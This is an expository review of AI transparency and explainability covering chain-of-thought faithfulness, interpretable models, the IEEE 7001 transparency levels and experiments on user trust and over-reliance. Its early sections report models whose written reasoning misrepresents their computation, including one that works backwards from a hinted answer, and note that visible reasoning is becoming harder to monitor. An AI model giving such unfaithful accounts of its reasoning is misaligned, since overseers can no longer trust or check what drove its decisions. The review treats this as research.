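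Such tests may make stated reasoning look less faithful than it is. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) strongly criticizes treating this reasoning as an explanation, but it cites Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. A model can follow a hint without writing down any intermediate steps, whereas it may need them to do a long calculation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. It also cites a study in which models kept writing steps long after they had settled on an answer.

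Stated reasoning therefore seems to be useful evidence of what influenced a decision, but weak evidence of what did not. An investigator has a good lead if the reasoning mentions the professor's opinion, but that opinion may have decided the matter even if the reasoning leaves it out. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), visible reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to what AI systems do.

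### Tracing the computation inside the network

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's account with what happened inside it. Anthropic's researchers did this with the Claude model that adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the one and add the tens. That method is correct, but the model had not used it. The researchers suggested that the model had learned to describe arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic during training.

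Internal tracing has also exposed reasoning that ran backwards. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. Its written steps looked like a normal calculation, but tracing showed that the model had started from the 4 and chosen an intermediate value, 0.8, that would lead there.

So far, the evidence is mixed on whether looking inside a network works better than asking the model. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that translate a network's internal signals into words or labelled features. They gave a second AI model a conversation and asked it to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change the first model's behaviour. The second model did no better with the tools than with the conversation alone. The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely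 connected the two. One tool's output stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour.

This result covers only tools that read signals. Karvonen and colleagues excluded methods that alter the signals and observe how the output changes, because using them comes close to running the experiment whose result the second model was supposed to predict. They also note that a tool with access to the network's weights or circuits might recover the missing links.

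They also found no sign that models have special knowledge of themselves. Two small models each learned to predict the effects of edits from data about their own behaviour and data about the other's. After the same training, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

### Is every simple explanation partly false?

Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, doubt that better methods could solve the problem. They point out that a complex system may weigh a million features of its input, while a person can take in only a handful. Any explanation simple enough for people must therefore be "a partially inaccurate simplification or a complete lie". They compare such an explanation to telling small children that babies come from a store.

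Rudin makes a similar argument about programs that imitate an opaque model in simpler terms. If the imitation matched the original in every case, nobody would need the original. Since it doesn't, some of its explanations must be wrong. If an imitation agrees with the original 90% of the time, 10% of its explanations are wrong, and the user does not know which ones.

An explanation can leave something out without getting anything wrong, but these arguments treat the two as the same. The story about the store names a false cause, whereas "Gemma got the range wrong because of the parameter names" leaves out billions of weights but names a cause that made nearly all the difference, as the experiment with "a" and "b" showed. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model. They aim for one that holds for inputs close to the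 one in question, which may be enough for somebody asking about a single decision. Miller found that people who ask why something happened rarely want every cause.

The reply works only when a few causes dominate. If a loan decision depended on thousands of small contributions, a list of the top five would suggest a simple reason where there was none, and Charisi and colleagues would be right. Engineers can check this by changing the five listed features and seeing whether the decision changes. The applicant usually cannot run that test and has to trust that somebody else has.

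### Models that people can read directly

Rudin recommends using models that are interpretable by design for high-stakes decisions, rather than relying on post-hoc explanations. The developer restricts the form of such a model, for example to a short list of rules or a sum of a few scores. The model is its own explanation, which is faithful because it is what the computer calculates.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its formula is secret. The news organisation ProPublica built a simpler model of its scores, found that this model used race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce scores that were calculated without it. COMPAS may be unfair in other ways, but ProPublica's model could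 not show which inputs COMPAS used.

COMPAS also requires more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If people enter 1% of them incorrectly, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and number of past crimes, predicts new arrests just as accurately. A judge could check it by hand and would see at once that it leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know COMPAS leaves this out too.

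The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the field, presents this as a general tendency, because rules and small decision trees are too simple for complex tasks, while deep networks do well on them but are opaque. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is unavoidable, at least for structured data (tables whose columns have a clear meaning). In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on the same data. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions far more than switching algorithms would have.

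Later comparisons mostly support Rudin on structured data. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, cite a study by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the trade-off. Their own comparison of 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets does not settle the question, because it includes no opaque models, but it does show that methods that search for very compact models take much longer to train. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 drug research tasks in which opaque models were slightly more accurate. An interpretable neural network in *XNNTab* (2025) matched the opaque models on some tables and trailed one of them on another. *Improving Explanations* (2026) still calls the existence of the trade-off contentious, partly because researchers have no objective measure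 of interpretability.

Rudin's position is harder to defend for images, speech and ordinary language. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and argues only that developers can build some forms of interpretability into such networks. Nobody has written a short list of rules that can drive a car through a city or repair a large program. A bank should try a readable credit model first, and should have to show a real gain in accuracy before using an opaque one. The maker of a driverless car doesn't have that option for the whole system. It can make some intermediate results readable, as Waymo does with its list of detected objects, but for the rest it depends on post-hoc explanations that its engineers have tested.

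## Who needs to understand the system, and how can that be measured?

The engineers who test a driverless car's explanations need different information from the passenger who hears them. Charisi and colleagues built their account of transparency around such differences, arguing that it is necessary to identify "what has to be transparent to whom". Their paper came out of a week of discussions in 2016 at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars.

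Charisi and colleagues distinguish four groups who need to understand machines that make ethical choices. Users may need to adjust a machine or take over from it. For example, the owner of a care robot might choose how much privacy it gives them, while a safety driver must know how the car's autopilot behaves in certain situations. Regulators, among whom the researchers include accident investigators, need to read the machine's ethical rules and find out what it was doing before an accident. Lawyers and ethicists who appear in court also need to know how the machine gets from its rules to a decision, which the manufacturer may regard as a trade secret. The public needs to understand enough to decide which machines it wants and to lobby politicians about them.

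A similar analysis underlies the IEEE's transparency standard. Alan Winfield, who co-wrote the seminar paper, chaired the group that drafted the standard. The IEEE authorised the project in December 2016, approved the final text as IEEE 7001-2021 five years later, and published it in March 2022.

### Five groups and what they need

The standard treats certifiers and accident investigators as separate groups, which makes five in all. According to Winfield and colleagues, users need to predict what a system will do. The user of a care robot, for example, would benefit from being able to ask, "What would you do if I fell down?" Members of the public, including bystanders, need to know that they are dealing with a machine and what data it collects about them.

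The other three groups are experts. Certifiers need evidence that the developer has verified the system (checked that it meets its specification) and validated it (checked that it is the right system for the job). At higher levels they may also need the source code and details of the training data. Investigators need to know what happened before and during an accident and, ideally, how the system reached its decisions. Lawyers and expert witnesses use the information the other groups have, and may also ask how the company manages quality and whether it assessed the ethical risks of its product.

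### A scale from 0 to 5

Winfield and colleagues noticed that transparency comes in degrees. After an accident, for instance, an investigator may be unable to find out anything, or may have a detailed timeline of events. Transparency can't be metered like energy consumption, so the standard instead sets thresholds from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most achievable) for each of the five groups.

The table abbreviates the levels for robots. Winfield and colleagues left level 5 for users undefined, so the entry here comes from a later draft reproduced in *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024).

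| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation in place of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's outputs |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log in an established format that also includes high-level decisions |
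| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | Tools that help investigators to visualise the log |

A robot at level 4 for investigators also meets levels 1 to 3, but the users' levels are not cumulative, so a designer could offer a simulation without a written manual. A well-designed robot probably meets level 1 already or could easily be made to. The drafters deliberately set the higher levels beyond common practice, and some of those levels depended on unfinished research. Charisi and colleagues had already proposed the functions at levels 3 and 4 for users. They suggested that a robot that simulates the consequences of its actions could answer "what would you do?" by showing the simulation on a laptop.

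An assessor tests a level by checking whether the required property is demonstrably present, so assessors do not have to agree on whether a robot's explanations deserve six or seven marks out of ten. However, the result gives little information about quality, because a clumsy "why" function and an excellent one both reach level 3.

A false explanation should fail the assessment because the standard requires honesty. But an assessor who only checks that the "why" function works might pass the delivery robot whose loudspeaker always gives a cyclist as the reason for its behavior, even when that is false.

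### Why "compliant" says very little

A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for at least one group. A robot with a good manual and no recording device would comply, although nobody could properly investigate an accident involving it. Winfield and colleagues therefore call it misleading to say that a system is compliant without giving its level for every group.

How transparent a system needs to be depends on how much harm it could do, so even a full set of levels does not show whether it is transparent enough. A single level 1 might be adequate for a harmless system. Winfield and colleagues recommend deciding through an ethical risk assessment, in which the developer considers how a product might hurt, deceive or otherwise wrong people. The British standard BS 8611 sets out a method for this.

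### A teddy bear and a hospital cleaner

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the standard with two fictional products. The first is RoboTED, an internet-connected teddy bear with a chatbot, cameras for eyes, and motors that let it shuffle and crawl. An earlier risk assessment found that children might become addicted to the toy or believe that it cared about them, that parents might trust it too much, and that hackers might break into it. It also found that investigating an accident would be almost impossible without a data log. The transparency assessment assumes that the designers have since added one.

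The second product is a vacuum cleaner for hospitals and care homes. Its maker, nextVac, has sold only to households until now. After visiting healthcare facilities, nextVac writes down the transparency levels it wants before starting the design. It then plans to carry out a risk assessment and revise the specification until the two are consistent.

| Group | RoboTED, as assessed | Cleaning robot, as specified |
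|---|---|---|
| Users | Levels 1 and 2: manual for parents, online visual guide | Levels 1 and 2: manual, online visual guide |
| Public | Level 1: the toy announces that it is a robot | Levels 1 and 2: obviously a machine, with lights and sounds to indicate what it is doing, visible sensors, and public information about stored data |
| Certifiers | Level 2: safety certificate, description of the toy and its validation | Level 3: the same kind of evidence, plus a simulation of the robot |
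| Investigators | Level 2: log of inputs, commands and outputs | Level 3: log that also includes high-level decisions |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | Level 2: ethical risk assessment | Level 4: certified quality management, ethical risk assessment, ethical governance and complete audit trails |

RoboTED's levels show a gap in transparency that simply calling it "compliant" would hide. If the chatbot said something that terrified a child, a level 2 log could show what the child said and what the toy replied, but not why the toy gave that reply. Investigators would need level 4 to find the reason, and if the chatbot is a large neural network, its developers may not know how to provide it.

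For the cleaning robot, nextVac also has to justify the levels it leaves out. It gives users no "why" or "what if" function because the robot has only a few behaviours and indicates them with lights and sounds. It gives investigators no log of reasons or visualisation tools because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. This seems sensible, since someone who knows a short list of rules can usually work out why the robot made a decision from the decision itself and the sensor readings. However, even simple rules can combine in surprising ways, as the Care-O-bot's did.

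Reasons are easiest to log in robots that follow written rules, where investigators need the log least. Level 4 matters much more for robots that learn, but they are much less likely to reach it. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that several of the higher levels require techniques that were not ready for use. They still think learning systems are worth assessing, especially if the assessment exposes such gaps.

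### Developers have no scale of their own

The standard is intended for designers, developers, manufacturers and operators, who use it to make a system transparent to the five groups but are not one of those groups themselves. Charisi and colleagues also left these users out of their four groups, although they wrote elsewhere in the paper that a system should not be a black box to the people who build and maintain it.

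The standard therefore has no scale to match the argument that developers need transparency to find faults. Winfield and colleagues remark that a naive user may need explanations of things that would be obvious to developers and engineers. That could justify the omission for a vacuum cleaner with a few rules, whose workings its developers can already see, but not for a large neural network.

Developers seem to be better served than other groups. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway*, surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build such systems or products based on them, and 56 policymakers. Among the builders, 53% said that current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 49% of policymakers and 28% of users. But the survey asked about features such as source citations, privacy policies and independent audits, and a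 builder could be satisfied with all of these without knowing why a model failed.

A development team could use the investigators' scale, since a log of decisions and reasons also helps with debugging. But the scale would not cover everything developers need, because they also have to know whether a correction will cause problems elsewhere, which an investigator reconstructing one accident does not.

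### The person who hears an explanation may not be the one who benefits

*Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017) lists eight types of transparency by purpose, the first of which is to help developers debug or improve a system. It also distinguishes the audience of an explanation from its beneficiary. When a bank explains a refused loan so that the applicant can challenge it, the applicant is both. But a company may also explain a decision so that customers feel comfortable enough to keep using its product, or so that they take some action. If Amazon tells a shopper why it is recommending a product, the shopper is the audience, but Amazon benefits when the shopper buys it.

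An explanation does not need to contain much information to work in this way. Weller cites a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues in which researchers tried to jump the queue at a library photocopier. When they asked to use the machine without giving a reason, 60% of people let them. Adding "because I'm in a rush" raised this to 94%, and adding "because I have to make copies", which everybody in the queue could have said, raised it to 93%. The researchers asked to make only a few copies, and people may examine reasons more carefully when more is at stake. Still, Weller's worry that companies might use empty explanations to soothe their users seems reasonable.

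A true explanation can also serve the wrong party, because the company may have picked it from many true ones. One software engineer whom Schor and colleagues interviewed imagined a malicious colleague who had three or four reasons for refusing a loan and chose the one that would cause the most offence. A lender could also pick the reason that the applicant was least likely to dispute. Both explanations would be true, so the standard's honesty requirement offers little protection, and an assessor might well award the level.

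### Do the levels make sense to designers?

Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 designers in late 2021 and interviewed 22 of them. They used "designers" as broadly as the standard does, and worked from a draft of the standard whose levels for users did not change significantly before publication. Each interviewee considered one of two scenarios from the standard's appendices, either a video website that moderates content or a lender that scores loan applicants. The researchers then presented one of the levels the standard recommends for that scenario (1, 2 or 3) and asked whether it was appropriate.

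Only four of the 22 said it was appropriate, half said it was appropriate only under certain conditions, and about a third said it was not. The lending scenario did worst. One product manager objected that rejected applicants would want to know how to improve their score, and that information they could not act on would only frustrate them.

Another objection is that the test can be hard to apply. Level 1 in this draft required "accessible information including scenarios and general principles of operation". An engineer with 30 years of experience pointed out that the requirement does not specify who the users are, what they want to know or whether any of them have a disability. Asked to imagine deciding whether a system met it, the engineer answered, "Nope, can't answer that question". If experienced engineers cannot give a yes or no, the standard loses the main advantage of its method.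 Winfield and colleagues had anticipated this difficulty. Their definitions had to be general enough for every autonomous system and precise enough for a yes-or-no test, and they sometimes could not foresee what a group would want transparency for.

The order of the levels is also questionable. Each level is supposed to be harder to provide than the one before, but half of the designers who answered rated interactive training material (level 2) as difficult, compared with 35% for level 3 and 39% for level 4. The designers may have underestimated how hard it is to produce an explanation that is both immediate and true.

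The study was small and relied heavily on the researchers' own contacts, mostly in France and elsewhere in Europe, and some participants struggled with the English. It measured what designers think users need, without asking any users. Schor and colleagues did not intend it as an evaluation of the whole standard, which explicitly offers no advice on design. Their results are better evidence that designers will not adopt the levels without help than that the levels are wrong. Eighteen of the 22 interviewees used no standards when designing the parts of a system that users see.

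### The standard in 2025 and 2026

Winfield and colleagues hoped that people would apply the standard to real systems and write more specific versions for fields such as healthcare and driverless cars. So far there is little public sign of either. The IEEE lists no active projects for the working group, and in mid-2026 the standard was still in force without amendments or corrections. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a framework for AI audits, cites the standard, but that does not show that anyone has used it to assess a product. Companies may have done so privately. The IEEE also runs an AI certification programme called CertifAIEd, which covers transparency, as IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* explains.

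The idea that different people need different information has spread, for example to the ISO/IEC (2025) taxonomy. Smith and colleagues go further and argue that no single transparency standard can serve everybody. Their criticism applies only partly to IEEE 7001, because it has a separate scale for each group.

Their survey also suggests that the groups may matter less than the drafters assumed. Users, builders and policymakers all cared most about accuracy and privacy. They differed more in what they believed was available. For example, 80% of builders but only 66% of users said the AI tool they had in mind provided privacy information. Smith and colleagues suspect that technically skilled people know where to look. If so, an assessor could correctly record a feature as present even though many of the people it is meant for would never find it.

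People also wanted different things for different tasks. When Smith and colleagues described a low-stakes request for information, 12% of users put a statement of what the system should not be used for among their three most useful features, compared with 44% when the request was about health.

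## Does knowing how a system decides help users trust it when they should?

According to the user-trust argument for transparency, information about how a system decides should help users understand it, and that understanding should help them judge when to trust it. Either step can fail. Users may learn little from the information, or they may learn a lot and still follow the system when it is wrong.

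### Calibrated trust, misuse and disuse

In a widely cited review of research on automation, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that a system will help people achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they have something to lose. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do reliably.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguish misuse, which is relying on automation too much, from disuse, which is neglecting it when it would help. Theodorou and colleagues give the example of a health care robot for elderly people. A patient who is afraid of the robot may refuse to use it and miss a treatment, while a patient who trusts it too much may keep using it after it has broken down. A design that made everybody trust the robot more would help the first patient but harm the second.

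Trust also differs from reliance, which is what a person does with a system's output. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust much, and that they may trust a system a lot just because it tends to agree with them.

A person can calibrate their trust to a system as a whole or to each of its decisions. Somebody who knows that a program is right 80% of the time knows how much to trust it overall, but still can't tell which of its recommendations are wrong. Explanations of single decisions are supposed to help with this harder task.

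### Watching a robot decide

The best-known evidence for the first step comes from *Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017), which used a small, cheap tracked robot that roams looking for people. A handwritten plan gives the robot six "drives", each with a priority and a condition that activates it. One drive stops the robot and signals for help when its motors are straining, and another makes it back away from a nearby obstacle. The researchers also built a display that shows the plan as a diagram and highlights each part as the robot carries it out.

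In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot moving around a pen with a researcher. For 23 of them, the video also included the display, though nobody explained it. Afterwards, the participants described in their own words what the robot was doing, why its lights flashed and what the person in the pen was doing. A researcher who did not know which video each participant had seen gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points. People who saw only the robot scored 1.86 out of 6 on average, and those who also saw the display scored 3.39.

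The second experiment used the real robot, at a science centre in Bristol. Over three days, the researchers switched the display on and off at intervals and questioned 55 adult visitors. The average score was 1.89 with the display off and 3.52 with it on. The researchers had matched the groups in advance in the first experiment, but here the groups depended on when people visited, so they were less evenly matched. Those who saw the display were eight years younger on average, and nine of them had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with five in the other group. However, the result was almost the same as in the first experiment.

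The display clearly helped, but even people who saw it scored little more than half the available points. Some participants with technical degrees still invented purposes for the robot. One suggested that it was building a 3D map and might be about to throw something into a bucket.

People were poor judges of whether they had understood. Among those who watched the video, 68% of the group without the display and 74% of the group with it said they understood the robot's objective, although the second group's answers were much more accurate. At the science centre, the display raised the share who said they understood from 50% to 89%.

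Wortham and colleagues did not measure trust, so their experiments support only the first step. They also chose a favourable case, a robot with a handwritten plan to display, which a neural network lacks. The second step may also be less straightforward than it sounds, because Wortham and Theodorou reviewed earlier research in *Robot transparency, trust and utility* and found the relationship between the three complex. For example, Theodorou and colleagues mention that some robots, such as companions for children, may be more useful the more people trust them, so transparency could make them less useful.

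### Explainability and reported trust

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined the results of 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024. It found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. The correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218), but it is weak. Squaring it shows that only about 4% of the variation in trust goes along with variation in explainability.

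The studies behind this average also differed widely in their results. The I² statistic, which estimates how much of the variation reflects real differences rather than chance, was 78%. The spread that Atf and Lewis report implies that the true correlation in a new study of the same kind would probably lie between zero and nearly 0.4. This variation is not surprising, because the studies covered everything from decision trees to deep networks and presented explanations in many ways.

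Who made a system can matter more to users than an explanation of how it works. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped design a tool that showed their personal carbon footprints. The residents valued the detailed account of how the tool calculated the figures, but it did not sway them much. They trusted the tool largely because researchers had made it, rather than a company that wanted to profit from it.

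About two thirds of the 90 studies measured trust mainly with questionnaires, and the analysis concentrates on systems other than generative AI. A more basic limitation is that a correlation with trust does not show whether the trust was deserved. Perfect explanations of one good system and one bad one should raise trust in the first and lower it in the second, so the average change might be zero. A salesperson with a misleading explanation could produce a much higher correlation. Atf and Lewis recognise this problem. They quote Rudin and colleagues, who wrote that interpretable models "could also engender distrust", because they only help people decide whether to trust. Atf and Lewis also distinguish between giving people all the relevant information and selecting information that will make them trust, but their analysis counts trust of both kinds.

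### Why more correct decisions can come with more accepted errors

To test whether an explanation improves calibration, researchers have to count how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. An invented example shows why they need both figures. A program makes 100 recommendations, each a choice between two options, and 80 are right. A user who rejects a recommendation takes the other option.

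| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 68 of 80 (85%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 of 20 (50%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 10 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Correct decisions in total | 78 | 82 |

The explanation increases the number of correct decisions from 78 to 82, but the user also accepts 14 bad recommendations rather than 10. The user has become more willing to follow the program in general, and worse at telling its good recommendations from its bad ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for good and bad recommendations has shrunk from 35 percentage points to 25. A company that measured only correct decisions would miss this and call the explanation a success.

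The total improves only because the program is usually right. If p is the share of recommendations that are right, and the user accepts a share r of the right ones and w of the wrong ones, then the share of correct decisions is

p · r + (1 − p) · (1 − w)

The explanation makes users more likely to accept the program's answer, by 10 percentage points when the answer is right and by 20 when it is wrong. If p is the proportion of answers that are right, the explanation helps only when 0.10p is greater than 0.20(1 − p), which means that p must be more than two thirds. If the program were right only 60% of the time, the explanation would reduce the number of correct decisions from 71 to 69 out of 100.

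Whether the explanation helps also depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. In the original example, the explanation prevents eight needless rejections but leads the user to accept four more errors. It therefore makes the outcome worse overall if accepting a bad recommendation is more than twice as harmful as rejecting a good one. That may well be the case when the user's main job is to catch the program's errors, since with the explanation they catch 6 out of 20 instead of 10.

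### Advice about loans

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, found a similar pattern in real people. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) They asked 306 people to judge ten loan applications with the help of an AI system that judged 70% of them correctly. Participants decided on each application alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds.

One group saw only the advice. The other four could also look up five types of explanation, such as which features of the application mattered most and the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. The second group found these explanations on a dashboard. The third got them by choosing questions in a chat, and the fourth used a similar chat that also referred to the reasons its members had given for their first decision. The last group could type any question to a chatbot built on OpenAI's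 language model GPT-4.

Because the researchers recorded each person's first decision, they could look separately at the cases in which only the person or only the AI was right:

| Group | Switched to the AI's answer when only the AI was right | Kept their own answer when only they were right | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% |
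| Chat with set questions | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Chat that referred to the user's reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| Language-model chatbot | 48% | 11% | 63% |

All four groups with explanations were much more likely than the first group to give up a correct answer for a wrong one. They also tended to accept more good advice, but the increase was statistically reliable only for the chat with set questions. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and the groups did not differ reliably in how many decisions they got right. Every group scored below the 70% it would have got by accepting all of the AI's advice.

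The chatbot's users gave up their own correct answers most often, even though they spent the most time on the study (62 minutes on average, compared with 22 for the group with advice only). They also did worse on a test of how well they understood the system. He and colleagues asked participants which three features had most influenced their own decisions, and compared the answers with a standard method's ranking of the features that influenced the AI. The chatbot users' answers matched this ranking less closely than those of people using the other three explanation interfaces. The test is imperfect, because people may know what the AI relies on and still prefer their own reasons, but the results don't support the idea that more fluent explanations improve understanding.

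He and colleagues suspect that the explanations gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, in which they believed they understood the system better than they did. People who reported more understanding and trust also tended to over-rely on the system more. This fits the interpretation but does not prove it, because the researchers did not manipulate the illusion itself.

### Answers with explanations, sources and contradictions

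Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how such explanations affect reliance. They gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, each with an answer from a fictional AI. Half of the answers were right. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

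| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average of people's accuracy on Theta's right and wrong answers. Without any help, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, because the researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both. Only adding sources raised agreement with right answers and clearly lowered it with wrong ones.

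However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, people who had clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The sources were real and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that bad links could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

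Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two thirds, but gave the populations as about 213 million and 430 million, which makes the share roughly half. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions therefore helped some readers notice an error, but people still usually accepted the wrong answer when its explanation contained evidence against it.

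These explanations gave reasons to believe an answer and were not intended to show how the model reached it, though many participants in a smaller study by the same researchers assumed they did both. The experiment therefore does not directly test transparency, but it shows how people react to the kind of explanation they now see most often.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI system that combined several kinds of data and was right in 75% of cases. Some saw only its overall advice, and others also saw separate advice based on each kind of data, explanations, or both. People followed right advice or overrode wrong advice in 61.8% of cases with the overall advice alone, and in 66.9% with everything. This increase doesn't show better calibration, because people followed the AI more often but were no better at spotting its mistakes, and they would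 have scored 75% by following it every time.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, which means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. They list example-based and feature-based explanations among the methods that had no effect on it. Twenty of the studies used people without relevant expertise, and seven used a simulated AI. Experts with something at stake might do better, though developers can also trust explanation tools too much. Most of the studies also measured each decision separately instead of following users over time. The owner of a care robot lives with it for months and sees many of its mistakes, so a single session with unfamiliar software may underestimate how well people learn when to trust a system.

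### When explanations reduce over-reliance

Explanations have reduced over-reliance in some experiments, so *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) goes too far when it lists the belief that explanations can calibrate trust among the field's false assumptions. The paper does cite evidence that people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people decide, perhaps without noticing, whether checking an AI's answer is worth the effort. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task alone. If a program answers a question about a text with a long explanation, for example, the user might as well read the text. An explanation should help only if it makes checking much easier.

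To test this, the researchers asked people to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, this path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could spot the mistake.

In a maze of 10 by 10 squares, which people could easily solve themselves, the highlighted path made no difference to over-reliance. It made no clear difference at 25 by 25 either. At 50 by 50, where finding the exit without help takes a long time, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions and chose the right exit more often than people who saw only the suggestion.

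The form of the explanation mattered just as much. When the researchers wrote the same path out in words ("left, left, up, right"), it worked no better than no explanation, because following written directions through a maze is tedious. When they coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. However, only 15 people saw that version, and few real systems could mark their own mistakes so clearly. If a program could detect that its path crossed a wall, its developers would do better to have it look for another path.

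People also checked the AI's answers more carefully when they had more to gain from it. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid participants a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and participants over-relied on the AI less with the larger bonus. For example, if the AI is wrong 20% of the time and checking catches every error, checking a maze earns an average of 0.2 cents more with the small bonus and 10 cents more with the large one.

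Higher stakes do not always help, however. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked 52 people to diagnose an invented bone disease from artificial X-rays of imaginary creatures, with advice from an AI that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. For one group the disease was mild and the promised bonus was £1.50; for the other it was life-threatening and the bonus was £4.50. The second group took longer over each diagnosis but accepted more wrong advice. Questionnaires about trust in the AI did not reveal this effect, as the median rating was 3.38 out of 5 in both groups.

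These results may be compatible. A person who works harder on a maze can find the right exit and be sure of it. Johnson suggests that the X-rays were complex enough to leave people unsure of their own judgement, and that pressure then made them defer to the AI. The X-ray study offered no explanations that would have made the AI's advice easier to check. It was also small, so the contradiction with the maze experiment needs further testing.

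The maze experiments support a narrower claim than the original argument for transparency. The highlighted path helped because it let people check the answer, and it would have helped even if the AI had found the exit by a different method. In fact there was no AI, so there was no real decision process to reveal. People can check a proof, a quotation with its source or a route on a map without knowing anything about the system that produced it.

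Many decisions cannot be checked the way a path through a maze can. If a program predicts that an applicant will not repay a loan, nobody can confirm the prediction from a list of the features that influenced it. The list can still reveal a bad reason. In the experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, the program that sorted posts about religion relied on the word "Posting", and anyone who learned that would have good grounds to distrust it. To expose a bad reason in this way, the explanation has to be faithful, and the user has to know enough about the subject to recognise the problem.

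The type of explanation can also matter. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports a study of 288 people in which counterfactual explanations improved accuracy on loan applications, but lists of influential features did not. Counterfactual explanations describe what would have to change for the AI to reach the opposite decision. Participants found them harder to understand than other types.

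Another approach is to use cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they accept advice. Software can, for example, make them wait for the AI's explanation or ask them why the recommendation might be wrong. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, an earlier experiment found that these measures led people to accept less wrong advice but also less right advice, and that people did best with the versions they liked and trusted least. Companies, however, have a reason to choose the versions customers prefer, which may be less effective.

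No single method seems to work everywhere. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared different forms of support across several studies and concluded that designers should match the support to the task. In practice, designers should test an explanation on a mix of right and wrong outputs before releasing it, and report how often users accept each kind.

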